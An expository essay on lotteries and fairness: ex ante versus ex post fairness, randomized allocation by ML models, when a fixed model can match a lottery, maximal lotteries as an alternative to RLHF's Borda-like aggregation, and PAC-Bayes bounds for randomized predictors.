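With these numbers, the mother should toss once and stop. However, Fleurbaey and colleagues find that concern for the worse off in each outcome still conflicts with even a minimal respect for people's own prospects. The conflict eases only if people who face no risk can influence the ranking, and that influence was already the main objection to Fleurbaey's earlier criterion.

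If past chances count, we also need a way to decide which ones. In Harsanyi's great lottery of life, for example, Bob had an even chance of being Ann. One reply is that the mother committed to letting this toss decide who gets this treat, while nobody made such a commitment about birth. But then whether the result is fair depends on a commitment as well as a chance, and it is hard to hold someone to a commitment that nobody else knows about.

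In experiments, many people side with Ben. Andreoni and colleagues asked participants to divide lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families, one of which would receive $10. A computer had already assigned ten of the twenty tickets, and the participant assigned the rest. If family A held all of the computer's tickets, a participant could equalize the chances by giving all ten of hers to family B. Some participants later learned that the winning ticket was one of theirs and could then reassign their tickets. Most commonly, participants equalized the overall chances at first, then split their own tickets five and five after learning this. In the example, that gives family A a 75% chance overall, by the same arithmetic as for Ben.

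About 40% of those asked preferred to commit to their first division and about 30% preferred to keep the option of changing it, but people prone to switching leaned towards keeping the option. Many who wrote instructions in advance asked for an even split if the winning ticket turned out to be one of theirs. So these participants were not simply failing to stick to a plan. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people most commonly follow a simple rule of equal treatment and apply it afresh at each stage. This suggests that public support for a lottery may not last once the result is known, though it doesn't show that Ben is right.

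### Myerson's timing effect

The same reversal can occur without a coin. Suppose a drug suits one of two patients better than the other, and a test will show which. A doctor can divide the dose, which if given whole provides 2 units of benefit to the patient it suits better or 1 unit to the other. An egalitarian doctor who waits for the test gives two thirds of the dose to the patient it suits less, so that each gets ⅔ of a unit. If she plans before the test, she can promise the whole dose to whichever patient it suits better. Each then expects 1 unit, which is more than ⅔. But after the test, the plan gives one patient 2 units and the other 0, and she will want to abandon it. A utilitarian doctor gives the whole dose to the patient it suits better, whether she decides before or after the test.

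Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved two theorems about this effect. The first concerns rules under which choosing early gives everyone the same expected utility as waiting. Such a rule must be utilitarian if it also never passes up an option that is better for everyone. The second theorem requires only that choosing early never leaves anyone worse off in expectation, but it adds the condition that removing options the rule wouldn't have chosen doesn't change its choice. A rule that meets these conditions must be utilitarian or egalitarian. Anyone who gives extra weight to equality must therefore expect their choice to depend on when they make it.

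### Claims and chances

In John Broome's theory of fairness, a lottery gives the loser something that lasts after the draw. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) starts from this theory. A person has a claim to a good when fairness is the reason she is owed it, whether because of need, desert or merit. Two patients who need the same kidney and are alike in every relevant way have equal claims. If a hospital gives the kidney to one of them without a lottery, it overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives both patients what Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction", the next best thing to the kidney. Broome adds that if equal claims require equal chances, a slightly weaker claim should still get some chance, so the chances should rise with the strength of the claim.

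The philosopher David Wasserman has doubted that the losers of a lottery receive a good by having had a chance. The losing patient gets no kidney, and her chance is worth nothing to her once it has failed. A skeptic can still favor the lottery because it keeps favoritism out of the choice. On that view, the lottery is fair but doesn't give the loser part of what she was owed.

Brad Hooker objects that if one person needs a medicine to survive and another needs it to save a finger, a weighted lottery will sometimes save the finger instead of the life. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places outright to the people with the strongest claims and fills the rest by lottery among people near the cutoff.

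They apply this to organizations that score applicants with a model and always choose the highest scores. Besides Broome's argument, they point out that the scores are uncertain, so an organization that always follows them will keep making the same mistakes. One of their remedies is a lottery over retrained models. They tested it on Swiss records of unemployed people, aiming to help the quarter most likely to stay out of work for at least a year. They trained eleven models on random halves of the training data. Everyone whom all eleven models ranked in the top quarter was selected for help, and a lottery filled the remaining places, weighting each person by the number of models that ranked them there.

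With random forests, a common type of model, the draw allotted 32% of the places, and the share of recipients who stayed unemployed for a year fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. With decision trees, whose predictions varied more, the draw allotted 74% of the places and the share fell from 62.9% to 61.5%. Randomizing lowered the share so little because the models' predictions barely distinguished between the people in the draw. The method helps with errors on which the models disagree, but a person whom all eleven models rank too low still gets no chance, however strong her claim is.

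Jain and colleagues recommend lotteries in some settings but not in criminal justice, because a court must judge each defendant on the facts of the case and not by comparison with other defendants.

### A toss for each applicant, or one secret draw

Suppose a college has room for about half of 100 equally qualified applicants. Model X would admit one half of them, and model Y the other half. The college could toss a coin for each applicant to decide which model to use. Or it could have tossed one coin in private, years ago, and used the chosen model for every applicant since. A simple calculation gives each applicant a one-half chance of admission either way.

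The single draw is more practical because it fills exactly 50 places, while the number admitted by separate tosses has a standard deviation of 5. But the single draw is much harder on people who reapply. Someone who applies five times has about a 3% chance of being rejected every time if the college makes a new toss each time, and a 50% chance if the same model always decides.

Broome's argument clearly supports the separate tosses, but its support for the secret draw is doubtful, because on his theory many claims arise only when there is a good to allocate. Someone who applied after the draw had no claim to a place when the coin landed. Bradley and Stefánsson also define a chance as an objective probability, not a measure of someone's ignorance, so her chance was already 0 or 1 by the time she applied. One could credit her with the chance she had before she was an applicant, but that brings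 back the lottery of life.

But the printer settles whether a scratch card wins before anybody buys it, and few buyers think that unfair. A skeptic about the value of chances can explain this by saying that nobody knew which cards would win, so nobody could favor anyone. The secret draw might be fair for the same reason. However, whether a scratch card wins doesn't depend on who buys it, while the decisions of X and Y depend on facts about the applicants. If X mostly admits people from cities and Y mostly admits people from rural areas, anyone who knows the models can tell which group each result of the coin flip would favor.

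Secrecy then becomes a serious problem. Bradley and Stefánsson note that a planner who wants a toss to be fair must settle who wins on heads before she learns how the coin landed. Suppose the college looks at the result and tosses again if it dislikes the winner. Its favored applicants then have a three-quarters chance, as Ben would, but an outsider can't distinguish this from a single fair toss. The college could remove the suspicion by publishing the odds and letting someone independent make the draw, although the same people would still lose every year.

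People who never had a fair chance may also deserve more help afterwards. Bardier and colleagues propose a family of formulas that give more weight, after the draw, to people whose prospects were worse. These formulas can justify a transfer to such a person even from someone who is no better off.

### Ex ante reasoning about algorithms

*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (Kinney 2025) uses ex ante reasoning to choose between algorithms. The many measures of accuracy and fairness often conflict. Kinney imagines one agent for each measure, who cares only about that measure. If every agent is indifferent between two lotteries over scores, the overall evaluation must rate the lotteries equally. Kinney calls this a minimal form of "ex ante egalitarianism" and uses Harsanyi's theorem to derive from it that the overall value is a weighted sum of utilities, one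 for each measure, plus a constant. The weights remain a matter for moral and political debate.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument from full information seems to count against this, since one of the two lotteries may risk a terrible score on one measure. Kinney concedes that their argument has force when the utilities belong to real people, because people are separate, so a gain to one doesn't cancel a loss to another. But the imaginary agents have no well-being to lose. Kinney also acknowledges that the weighted sum depends on the indifference condition. The sum doesn't follow from the alternative principle, which says that the overall evaluation must prefer whatever all the agents strictly prefer.

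The reply justifies adding up scores but not averaging over the people whom the models affect, and in Kinney's framework the timing of the draw still matters. Suppose model X wrongly rejects 40% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men, and model Y does the reverse. One of Kinney's measures scores fairness by the size of the gap between these two rates. If a coin toss picks one model permanently, the gap is 20 points either way, so the toss doesn't improve the expected score. But Kinney's definition of an algorithm allows for randomness in each prediction. Software that tosses a coin for each applicant therefore counts as one algorithm, which wrongly rejects 30% of both groups and has no gap.

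### Lotteries over acceptable outcomes

Sometimes a lottery can draw only among outcomes that are each good enough. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (Igarashi and Oh, 2026) describes a line of research on such lotteries, called "best of both worlds". Suppose two people each value a bicycle at 10 and a lamp at 2. If a coin flip gives both items to one of them, each expects 6. If the winner gets the bicycle and the loser gets the lamp, each still expects 6, but both get something.

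The second lottery also passes a standard test, envy-freeness up to one good, in every outcome. The test allows a person to envy someone else's share only if removing one good from that share would end the envy. An outcome passes if the loser gets the lamp, because the winner would have nothing without the bicycle, but fails if the loser gets nothing, because the winner would still have the lamp. Chen and Long cite a proof by Aziz and colleagues that, when the goods are all known in advance and their values add up, some lottery always passes this test in every outcome and leaves nobody envious in expectation.

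A lottery can't guarantee a higher standard for every outcome than a fixed rule can. Chen and Long prove this for goods that arrive one at a time. If every possible outcome of a randomized algorithm meets some standard, a fixed rule can give each good to the first person on a list who had any chance of getting it under that algorithm. The result is one of the algorithm's possible outcomes, so it meets the same standard. A lottery only divides chances among acceptable outcomes that already exist. The developer with models A and B has none, because each model breaks one of the rules.

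Igarashi and Oh show how much ex ante and ex post fairness can differ when the value of the goods is uncertain. In their example, Tina fishes only for tuna and Sam only for salmon, and they are dividing three fishing grounds. Two of the grounds each yield 5 tons of tuna and 5 tons of salmon. The third is unexplored and, for each fish independently, holds 1,000 tons with probability 1% and otherwise none. If Tina takes both known grounds and Sam takes the unexplored one, each expects 10 tons, so the division is fair ex ante. But it is free of envy ex post only if Sam's ground has salmon and no tuna, which happens with probability 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If instead each takes one known ground and Sam also gets the unexplored one, Tina envies him ex ante. She envies him ex post only if the unexplored ground has tuna, so this division is free of envy ex post with probability 0.99.

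A coin toss can combine the advantages of both. Each person takes one known ground, and they toss for the unexplored one. Before the toss, each expects 10 tons, and the probability of no envy after the fishing is still 0.99. But between the toss and the fishing, the loser expects 5 tons and values the winner's share at 15, so she has Ben's complaint.

The conflict depends on how extreme the unexplored ground is. Igarashi and Oh consider the case where catches follow the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, and each ground has the same average catch for everyone. They prove that in this case any division that is fair ex ante also has the highest possible probability of being envy-free afterwards.

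Good outcomes can also be unattainable because people have reasons to lie. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study where to build a facility when people report their own locations. If two people live two miles apart and a coin flip puts the facility at one of their homes, each expects to travel one mile, but one of them always travels two. The midpoint would be one mile from both, but either person could pull it closer by reporting a home farther from the other's. For people along a line, flipping a coin between the two outermost reported locations gives nobody a reason to lie and makes the largest expected distance as small as possible. But no rule that keeps people honest can guarantee that the expected value of the largest distance will be less than 1.5 times the optimum.

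Citizens' assemblies are panels of residents chosen by lot to advise on public questions. Quotas rule out unrepresentative panels but make volunteers' chances unequal. Suppose 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of ten, in a town where half the adults have degrees. A plain lottery gives every volunteer a 10% chance, but about one time in ten it produces a panel made up entirely of graduates. A quota of five from each group prevents this, but it lowers a graduate's chance to about 6% and raises a non-graduate's to 25%. When quotas for age, region and education overlap, some volunteers may fit into very few of the permitted panels. Organizers can then set the odds of drawing each permitted panel to make the lowest chance any volunteer has as high as possible.

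## When one model can match the lottery

A developer who would rather avoid a lottery can look for a single model that does just as well. If only one average matters, such a model always exists. Suppose a lottery over 100 models has an average unsafe rate of 10%. If every model had a rate above 10%, the average would be above 10% too, so at least one model has a rate of 10% or less. The same argument works for any lottery and any single quantity.

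We can't tell from the argument which model that is or how many such models there are. If 99 of 100 models act unsafely on 10.1% of tasks and the other does on 0.1%, the average is exactly 10%, but a randomly drawn model has a 99% chance of exceeding a 10% limit. Even when half the models qualify, finding one can take a lot of testing. To distinguish a rate of 9.9% from 10.1%, a developer would need about 360,000 test tasks per model just to reduce the standard error to a quarter of the difference.

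### Several averages at once

With several rules, there may be no such model. In the coin example, A (90% completed, 20% unsafe) meets only the completion rule, and B (40% completed, none unsafe) meets only the safety rule. The argument above shows that each rule is met by some model, but a model that meets one rule may not meet the others.

Combining the rules into one score doesn't help. Suppose the developer scores each model by its completion rate minus 2.5 times its unsafe rate. A scores 90 − 50 = 40, B scores 40, and so does every lottery over the two. The score is a single average, so some model scores at least as high as the coin, but that model still breaks a rule.

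The reason is easier to see on a graph with the unsafe rate on the horizontal axis and the completion rate on the vertical axis. A is the point (20, 90) and B is the point (0, 40). Every lottery over them lies on the straight line from A to B, at a position set by its odds. The two rules allow only the region to the left of 10 and above 60. The part of the line between (8, 60) and (10, 65) is in that region, but A and B are both outside it.

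With three models, the lotteries fill a triangle. In general, they fill the convex hull of the models' points, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, and each of its corners is a single model. A rule about one average allows everything on one side of a straight line. If all the corners are on the forbidden side, so is the whole hull, so whenever a lottery satisfies the rule, at least one single model does too. Two rules together allow only a wedge, and the hull can overlap the wedge without having a corner in it, so a lottery can satisfy both rules when no single model does.

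The same is true of controllers that make a series of decisions. In problems with finitely many states and actions, the expected outcomes that randomized policies can achieve are exactly the convex hull of those that deterministic policies can achieve. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) cite this standard result in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*.

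### How many models a lottery needs

A lottery that is the best possible on one measure, subject to limits on *m* other averages, needs at most *m* + 1 models. If it uses more, the developer can change the models' probabilities in a way that adds up to zero and leaves all *m* averages as they were, because these conditions are *m* + 1 linear equations with more than *m* + 1 unknowns and so have a solution other than zero. Shifting the probabilities in that direction or the opposite one can't improve the measure, because the lottery was already the best possible, so the measure doesn't change. The developer can therefore keep shifting until one model's probability reaches zero, drop that model, and repeat until only *m* + 1 are left.

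For example, suppose there is also a model C that acts unsafely on 8% of tasks and completes 58%. A lottery with 40% on A, 35% on B and 25% on C has an unsafe rate of 10% and completes 64.5%. A lottery with 40% on A and 60% on B has the same unsafe rate as C but completes 60%. Splitting C's 25% between A and B in those proportions therefore gives a fair coin between A and B, which keeps the unsafe rate at 10% and completes 65%. This example has one limit, on unsafe actions, so two models are enough. With no limits, the same proof leaves one model, which agrees with the argument about single averages.

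### What a randomly drawn model inherits

If the developer draws a model and keeps it, Markov's inequality limits how bad it is likely to be. If a share *s* of the draws have an unsafe rate of at least *t*, those draws add at least *s* × *t* to the average, so *s* is at most the average divided by *t*. The coin between A and B reaches this bound exactly, so a tighter bound requires knowing more about the lottery. When *t* equals the average, the bound is 100%, which gives no information about how often a draw satisfies the original rule.

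Having several limits can make the best available model worse, but if a lottery satisfies *m* limits on average, some model in it exceeds no limit by more than a factor of *m*. If each of a model's rates is divided by its limit, the sum of these ratios averages at most *m* over the lottery. Some model's sum is therefore at most *m*, and so is each of its ratios.

For A and B, the completion rule is equivalent to a 40% limit on failures. A's ratios are 20/10 = 2 and 10/40 = 0.25, and B's are 0 and 60/40 = 1.5. B has the lower total, and its failure rate is 1.5 times the limit. In general, the factor *m* can't be any smaller. Suppose each of *m* models has *m* times the limit on a different rate and zero on all the others. An even lottery over them meets every limit exactly, but each model exceeds one limit by a factor of *m*. A developer with two rules may tolerate that, but one with twenty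 safety rules probably won't.

### Averaging predictions and averaging weights

The developer can also run all the models and average their predictions. This gives one fixed predictor, but every query requires running every model. Averaging works well when the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the average prediction is then never more than the average of the losses. For two models this is the definition of convexity, and for more we can combine the models one at a time.

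Suppose one model puts the chance of rain at 90%, another puts it at 50%, and it rains. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Averaging the two forecasts gives 70%, which has a squared error of 0.09. For squared error, the reduction in error always equals the variance of the predictions, here 0.04, so averaging helps most when the models disagree.

Averaging the models' predictions also avoids the problem that arises with several rules, because by Jensen's inequality the average prediction is at least as good as the lottery on every input and for every convex loss. If a lottery satisfies separate limits on squared error for city and rural users, the averaged predictor satisfies both, and the same would be true with a hundred groups.

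But the inequality doesn't help with A and B, because no action is halfway between deleting a file and leaving it alone. It also doesn't apply to counts of right and wrong answers. Suppose that on every question two of three classifiers are wrong, and each is wrong equally often. Then a randomly drawn classifier is right a third of the time, while a majority vote is never right.

Averaging neural networks' weights is different from averaging their predictions, and Jensen's inequality doesn't cover it. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of its input *x*. One unit multiplies *x* by 1 and the other multiplies it by −1. Each unit outputs its result if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. A second network with the same units in the opposite order computes the same function. Averaging the two networks' predictions therefore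 still gives the absolute value of *x*, but averaging their weights makes both units multiply *x* by 0, so the resulting network always outputs zero.

For a model whose output is linear in its weights, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the outputs. Averaging weights can also work well for networks from the same training run, whose weights are often close together. But the result is a new model, and its developer has to test it like any other.

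### Dividing the inputs between models

The developer could also send some tasks to A and the rest to B by a fixed rule. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Relations Among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures*, proved that such a division can reproduce a lottery's averages exactly if no single input has positive probability. Precisely, let ηⱼ(*x*) be the probability that a randomized rule makes decision *j* on input *x*, where there are finitely many possible decisions. Let μ₁, …, μₚ be the quantities to preserve, such as the share of tasks in a set of inputs, or the share of all tasks on which A would act unsafely and whose inputs lie in that set. If these measures are "atomless", meaning that none of them concentrates a positive amount on an input or set that nobody can divide further, there are separate sets of inputs *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ that together cover everything and satisfy

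μₖ(*S*ⱼ) = ∫ ηⱼ(*x*) dμₖ(*x*) for every *j* and *k*.

The fixed rule makes decision *j* on every input in *S*ⱼ.

We can prove the result for A and B with a sliding window. Suppose each task has a difficulty between 0 and 1 that varies continuously, and A has at least a small chance of acting unsafely at every difficulty. The window starts at 0 and extends until it contains half of A's unsafe actions. It then slides right until it reaches 1, with its right end adjusted so that it always contains half of them. The final window covers exactly the part of the range that the first one left out.

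If A replaced B everywhere, it would complete 50 more tasks in every 100. If the window contains a share *q* of these extra tasks at the start, it contains 1 − *q* at the end. The share changes continuously in between, so at some point it is exactly one half. The developer fixes the window there and sends the tasks inside it to A and the others to B. The unsafe rate is then 10% and the completion rate is 40% + 25% = 65%, the same as with the coin.

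A theorem by Lyapunov can replace the window for any finite number of measures and any odds. It guarantees a set that contains the chosen share of every measure. For more than two models, Dvoretzky and colleagues apply the theorem repeatedly. If the odds are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, they first cut out a set with a share *c*₁ of every measure, then take a share *c*₂/(1 − *c*₁) of what remains, and continue in the same way. If the odds vary from input to input, they first find a rule that has the same averages but uses only finitely many odds. They then divide each region where the odds are constant in the same way.

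The theorem also extends to decisions over time. Feinberg and Piunovskiy consider control problems in which no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after an action. They prove that for any policy, even one that randomizes and depends on the past, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state has the same expected total discounted reward on each of finitely many criteria. The result holds for a fixed distribution of starting states.

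### What breaks the theorem

An input that occurs with positive probability can make a lottery strictly better than any fixed rule. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (Singh and Khim, 2021) gives an example in which all cases look the same to the classifier. Suppose half of the cases are positive, and a classifier's score is the share of all cases that it correctly calls positive times the share that it correctly calls negative. A fixed classifier gives every case the same answer, so one of the shares is zero and the score is zero. Flipping a fair coin for each case makes both shares one quarter, for a score of 1/16.

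Their second example shows how easily discarding information can create this problem. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that a case is positive is zero in the lowest third, one half in the middle third and one in the top third. The best randomized classifier tosses a coin in the middle third and scores 25/144. A deterministic classifier that answers "positive" for every input above 0.5 gets the same score by dividing the middle third in two. Singh and Khim state that deterministic classifiers score at most 1/6, or 24/144, but that limit applies only to those that set a cutoff on the chance of being positive, and so treat the whole middle third alike. A developer who keeps only a rounded risk score may therefore need to randomize when the full data would make it unnecessary.

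A single common input can also double a fixed classifier's error when someone has tampered with the training data. In *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, the randomized classifiers have an error rate close to the share of corrupted data, while in some cases no fixed classifier can guarantee less than twice that share. Suppose one input makes up 20% of all cases, and an adversary corrupts 10% of the data so that this input appears equally often with each label. A fixed classifier has to choose one label and may be wrong on the full 20%, while choosing by coin flip gives an error of 10% on average, whichever label is right.

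An approximate version of the theorem is easy to build when every input is rare. The construction in the paper's lemma divides the inputs into many regions, each with probability at most 1/*M*, then draws one classifier from the lottery for each region and keeps those choices. Good and bad draws mostly cancel out. With *M* = 738, the fixed classifier's error exceeds the lottery's by more than 5 percentage points with probability at most 2.5%. Individual inputs may have positive probability here as long as it is small, and uniformly random strings of ten bits are long enough. Unlike the window, this method doesn't require the developer to know where each classifier goes wrong.

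The window is also more sensitive than the coin to changes in the tasks people bring. The coin's unsafe rate is half of A's on any set of tasks, but the window guarantees this only for the population that the developer measured. If users later bring only tasks from inside the window, A handles all of them. A developer can choose a division that works for a finite list of populations at once, but *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* (Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) gives counterexamples for infinite lists.

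*On a generalization of the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2017) proves that the list of populations can be infinite if the populations differ only in how common each level of difficulty is, and tasks of the same difficulty still vary continuously in some other way, such as their exact arrival time. One fixed rule can then divide the tasks at every level of difficulty and preserve the averages for all the populations. The rule uses the arrival time in place of a coin flip, much as it could use a hash of the input.

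### When the answer faces an opponent

Dvoretzky and colleagues also state their theorem for games in which an opponent has finitely many strategies and each produces a continuous distribution of inputs. For any randomized rule in such a game, some fixed rule does as well against every strategy. But when many people type the same prompt into a language model, there is only one input, and a fixed rule can't divide it among different responses.

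Suppose three people rank the possible answers to a question about the best color. The first ranks them red, blue, green, the second green, red, blue, and the third blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. If a model always gives the same color, there is another color that two of the three people prefer to it.

An even lottery over the colors avoids this. Against a rival that always answers red, it ties if it draws red, wins with two thirds of people if it draws green, and wins with one third if it draws blue. If a tie counts as one half, its average is (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2, and the same is true against blue and green. Against any particular rival, some color does at least as well as the lottery, but which color does so depends on the rival.

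The even lottery is an example of a maximal lottery. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) defines this as a lottery that wins at least half the time on average against every other lottery, and credits the idea to Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984). One always exists when there are finitely many responses. This follows from a game in which two players each choose a response and a randomly chosen person picks the winner. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a lottery that guarantees them the value of the game. The players' positions are identical and their chances of winning add up to one, so that value is one half.

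*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes training language models to follow maximal lotteries. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's choices between pairs of responses to train a reward model that scores responses, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring ones. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with ideal data, these scores rank responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. This is the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method.

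In the color cycle, all three answers have the same Borda score, so small training errors determine which one the model favors. RLHF multiplies a response's starting probability by e^(β × reward), where a larger β means stronger training. Suppose the colors start out equally likely and noise makes green's reward 0.1 higher than the others. With β = 50, green's probability rises to about 99%.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and 2,048 simulated comparisons drawn from the three rankings. After RLHF, the model always answered green. They trained another copy by self-play, in which the model learns to produce answers that people prefer to its other answers. This copy gave each color about 33% of the time. They also prove that a family of such methods, known as Nash learning from human feedback, leads to maximal lotteries.

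When one response beats every other by majority vote, a maximal lottery always picks it. In another test, three people in five rank blue first, then red, then green, while the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue wins every majority vote, and the self-play model almost always chose it, but the RLHF model almost always chose red, which has the highest Borda score. When the experimenters removed green, which nobody ranks first, the RLHF model switched to blue.

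It is less clear how often a lottery is necessary. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that under a general model of random preferences, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, and that Nash learning will then very probably mix several responses. In the data that *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) examines, however, the response with the highest Borda score beat all the others in 73.8% of samples of 64 responses. A fixed answer loses nothing in those samples, but it has no such guarantee in the rest.

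Many developers set a model's temperature to zero, which removes the lottery because the model then always gives its most likely answer. In the three-color cycle, that answer depends on tiny differences between probabilities near one third. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) makes the related point that any fixed choice in such a cycle arbitrarily favors one of three equally large groups. With a fixed choice, the guaranteed share of comparisons won against the worst rival falls from one half to one third.

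A response that the maximal lottery strongly favors can still lose a majority vote to another response. Suppose two people rank three responses *a*, *b*, *c*, two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and one ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*. The maximal lottery gives *a* a probability of 60% and the other two 20% each. A model that always gives the most likely response returns *a*, but three of the five people prefer *c*. Lowering the temperature only partway causes a smaller version of the same problem. A temperature of one half squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises *a* to about 82%, and the model then wins only about 45% of comparisons with *c*.

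Drawing once and giving everyone the same answer has the same effect as a temperature of zero, because a rival can respond to the answer after the draw. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) builds a training method on this order of moves, in which one policy answers first and a second responds. In a majority cycle, the second policy can always find an answer that most people prefer. A developer who wants each user to see a stable answer could instead draw once per user. In the color cycle, a third of users would get each color, and the average win rate against any rival that gives everyone the same color would still be one half. But a rival that knew which color each user had received could win two thirds of the comparisons.

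## Error bounds for randomly drawn predictors

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds are among the best-known guarantees for a lottery over models. Each bound limits how often the lottery will be wrong on new data, given how often it was wrong on the training data. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, describe the usual setting, in which the software draws a fresh model for each prediction. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, give breast cancer diagnosis as an example where this is unsuitable, because a patient should get one consistent answer. Researchers have found several ways to turn these bounds into guarantees for a fixed predictor.

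### The standard bound

A PAC-Bayes bound involves two distributions over models. The developer fixes the prior, *P*, before seeing the training data and chooses the posterior, *Q*, afterwards, usually to favor models that made few errors. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the developer doesn't have to use Bayes' rule or believe the prior. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but it is weaker.

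The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(*Q*‖*P*), measures how far the posterior *Q* has moved from the prior *P*. It is the average of ln(*Q*(*h*)/*P*(*h*)) over models *h* drawn from *Q*. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and large if models with high probability under *Q* had little probability under *P*.

Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) give a standard bound in the form that McAllester introduced. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, every posterior *Q* satisfies

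*R*(*Q*) ≤ *r*(*Q*) + √((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*m*/δ)) / (2*m*)).

Here *m* is the number of training cases, and δ is the allowed chance that the training data are so unrepresentative that the bound fails. *R*(*h*) is the probability that a single model *h* gets a new case wrong, and *r*(*h*) is the share of training cases it gets wrong. *R*(*Q*) and *r*(*Q*) are the averages of these rates over models drawn from *Q*. The training cases must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the new ones.

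Suppose a developer has 20,000 spam filters, all written in advance, and 10,000 labeled messages. The prior gives every filter the same probability, and the posterior gives equal probability to the 20 filters that did best on the messages. Each one's probability rises from 1/20,000 to 1/20, so the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. With δ at 5%, the other logarithm is ln 4,000, or about 8.3. The margin is then √(15.2/20,000), or about 2.8 percentage points. If the 20 filters misclassify 2.2% of the training messages on average, the lottery over them misclassifies at most 5.0% of new messages.

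The proof begins with a single model *h* fixed in advance. Its training error *r*(*h*) is rarely far from its true error *R*(*h*), and the average of e^(2*m*(*R*(*h*) − *r*(*h*))²) over possible training sets is at most 2√*m*. The same limit holds on average over the prior *P*, because *P* doesn't depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prior's average for the actual training set is at most 2√*m*/δ. The KL divergence then limits how much more weight the posterior *Q* can give than *P* to models with large gaps between training and true error. For any function *f*, the average of *f* under *Q* is at most KL(*Q*‖*P*) plus the logarithm of the average of e^*f* under *P*. Setting *f* to 2*m*(*R*(*h*) − *r*(*h*))² and rearranging gives the bound.

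Researchers often use a tighter version by Seeger and Maurer. It measures the gap between the two error rates with a KL divergence as well, instead of their squared difference. In the example, it lowers the limit from 5.0% to about 3.1%.

### Why the bound needs a lottery

The standard bound holds with high probability over training sets, but it limits only the expected error over the lottery. The 5.0% limit applies to the average over the 20 filters, and it would still hold if 19 of them misclassified 1% of new messages and the other misclassified 81%. If the developer draws one filter and keeps it, Markov's inequality gives no useful limit on that filter's error rate at 95% confidence.

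Because the list of filters is finite, the developer could avoid the lottery. *Occam's hammer* (Blanchard and Fleuret, 2007) describes an older method, called Occam's razor, which divides the 5% chance of failure among all 20,000 filters. The method guarantees that no filter's true error exceeds its training error by more than 2.5 points, which is slightly less than the 2.8-point margin for the average.

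The Occam's razor bound doesn't work for neural networks whose weights can vary continuously, because a prior can't give positive probability to every such network. A posterior that always picks the same network usually has an infinite KL divergence from the prior. Adding noise to the weights makes the divergence finite. If the prior and the posterior both add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight, and their centers are a distance *d* apart, the divergence is *d*²/(2σ²). If *d* is 20σ, the divergence is 200, and the margin for 10,000 training cases is 10.2 percentage points. Halving σ while keeping *d* fixed raises the divergence to 800 and the margin to 20.1 points.

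So the developer has a reason to add as much noise as possible without causing many more errors. The lottery comes from the method of proof, and people may not want random predictions for their own sake. The developer can also reduce the divergence by moving the prior closer to the posterior. Rivasplata and colleagues cite earlier work that trains the prior on one part of the data and computes the bound on the rest.

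### Taking a majority vote

The oldest general way to get a fixed predictor is to let all the models vote, each weighted by its posterior probability. The vote errs at most twice as often as a randomly drawn model, so a 5% limit on the random predictor's error rate implies a 10% limit for the vote. Whenever the vote is wrong, the models that give the right answer hold at most half of the weight, so a randomly drawn model is wrong on that input with probability at least one half. If the vote is wrong on a share *V* of inputs, the random predictor's error rate is therefore at least *V*/2.

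The vote's error rate can be twice that of a randomly drawn filter. Suppose half of the 20 filters misclassify the same 10% of messages, and no filter misclassifies anything else. A randomly drawn filter is wrong 5% of the time, and the vote is wrong 10% of the time if a tie counts as an error. But if each filter is wrong on 5% of messages and their errors are independent, the vote is wrong on only about one message in 90 million. The limit on the vote's error rate is 10% in both cases, because it doesn't account for how often the filters are wrong together.

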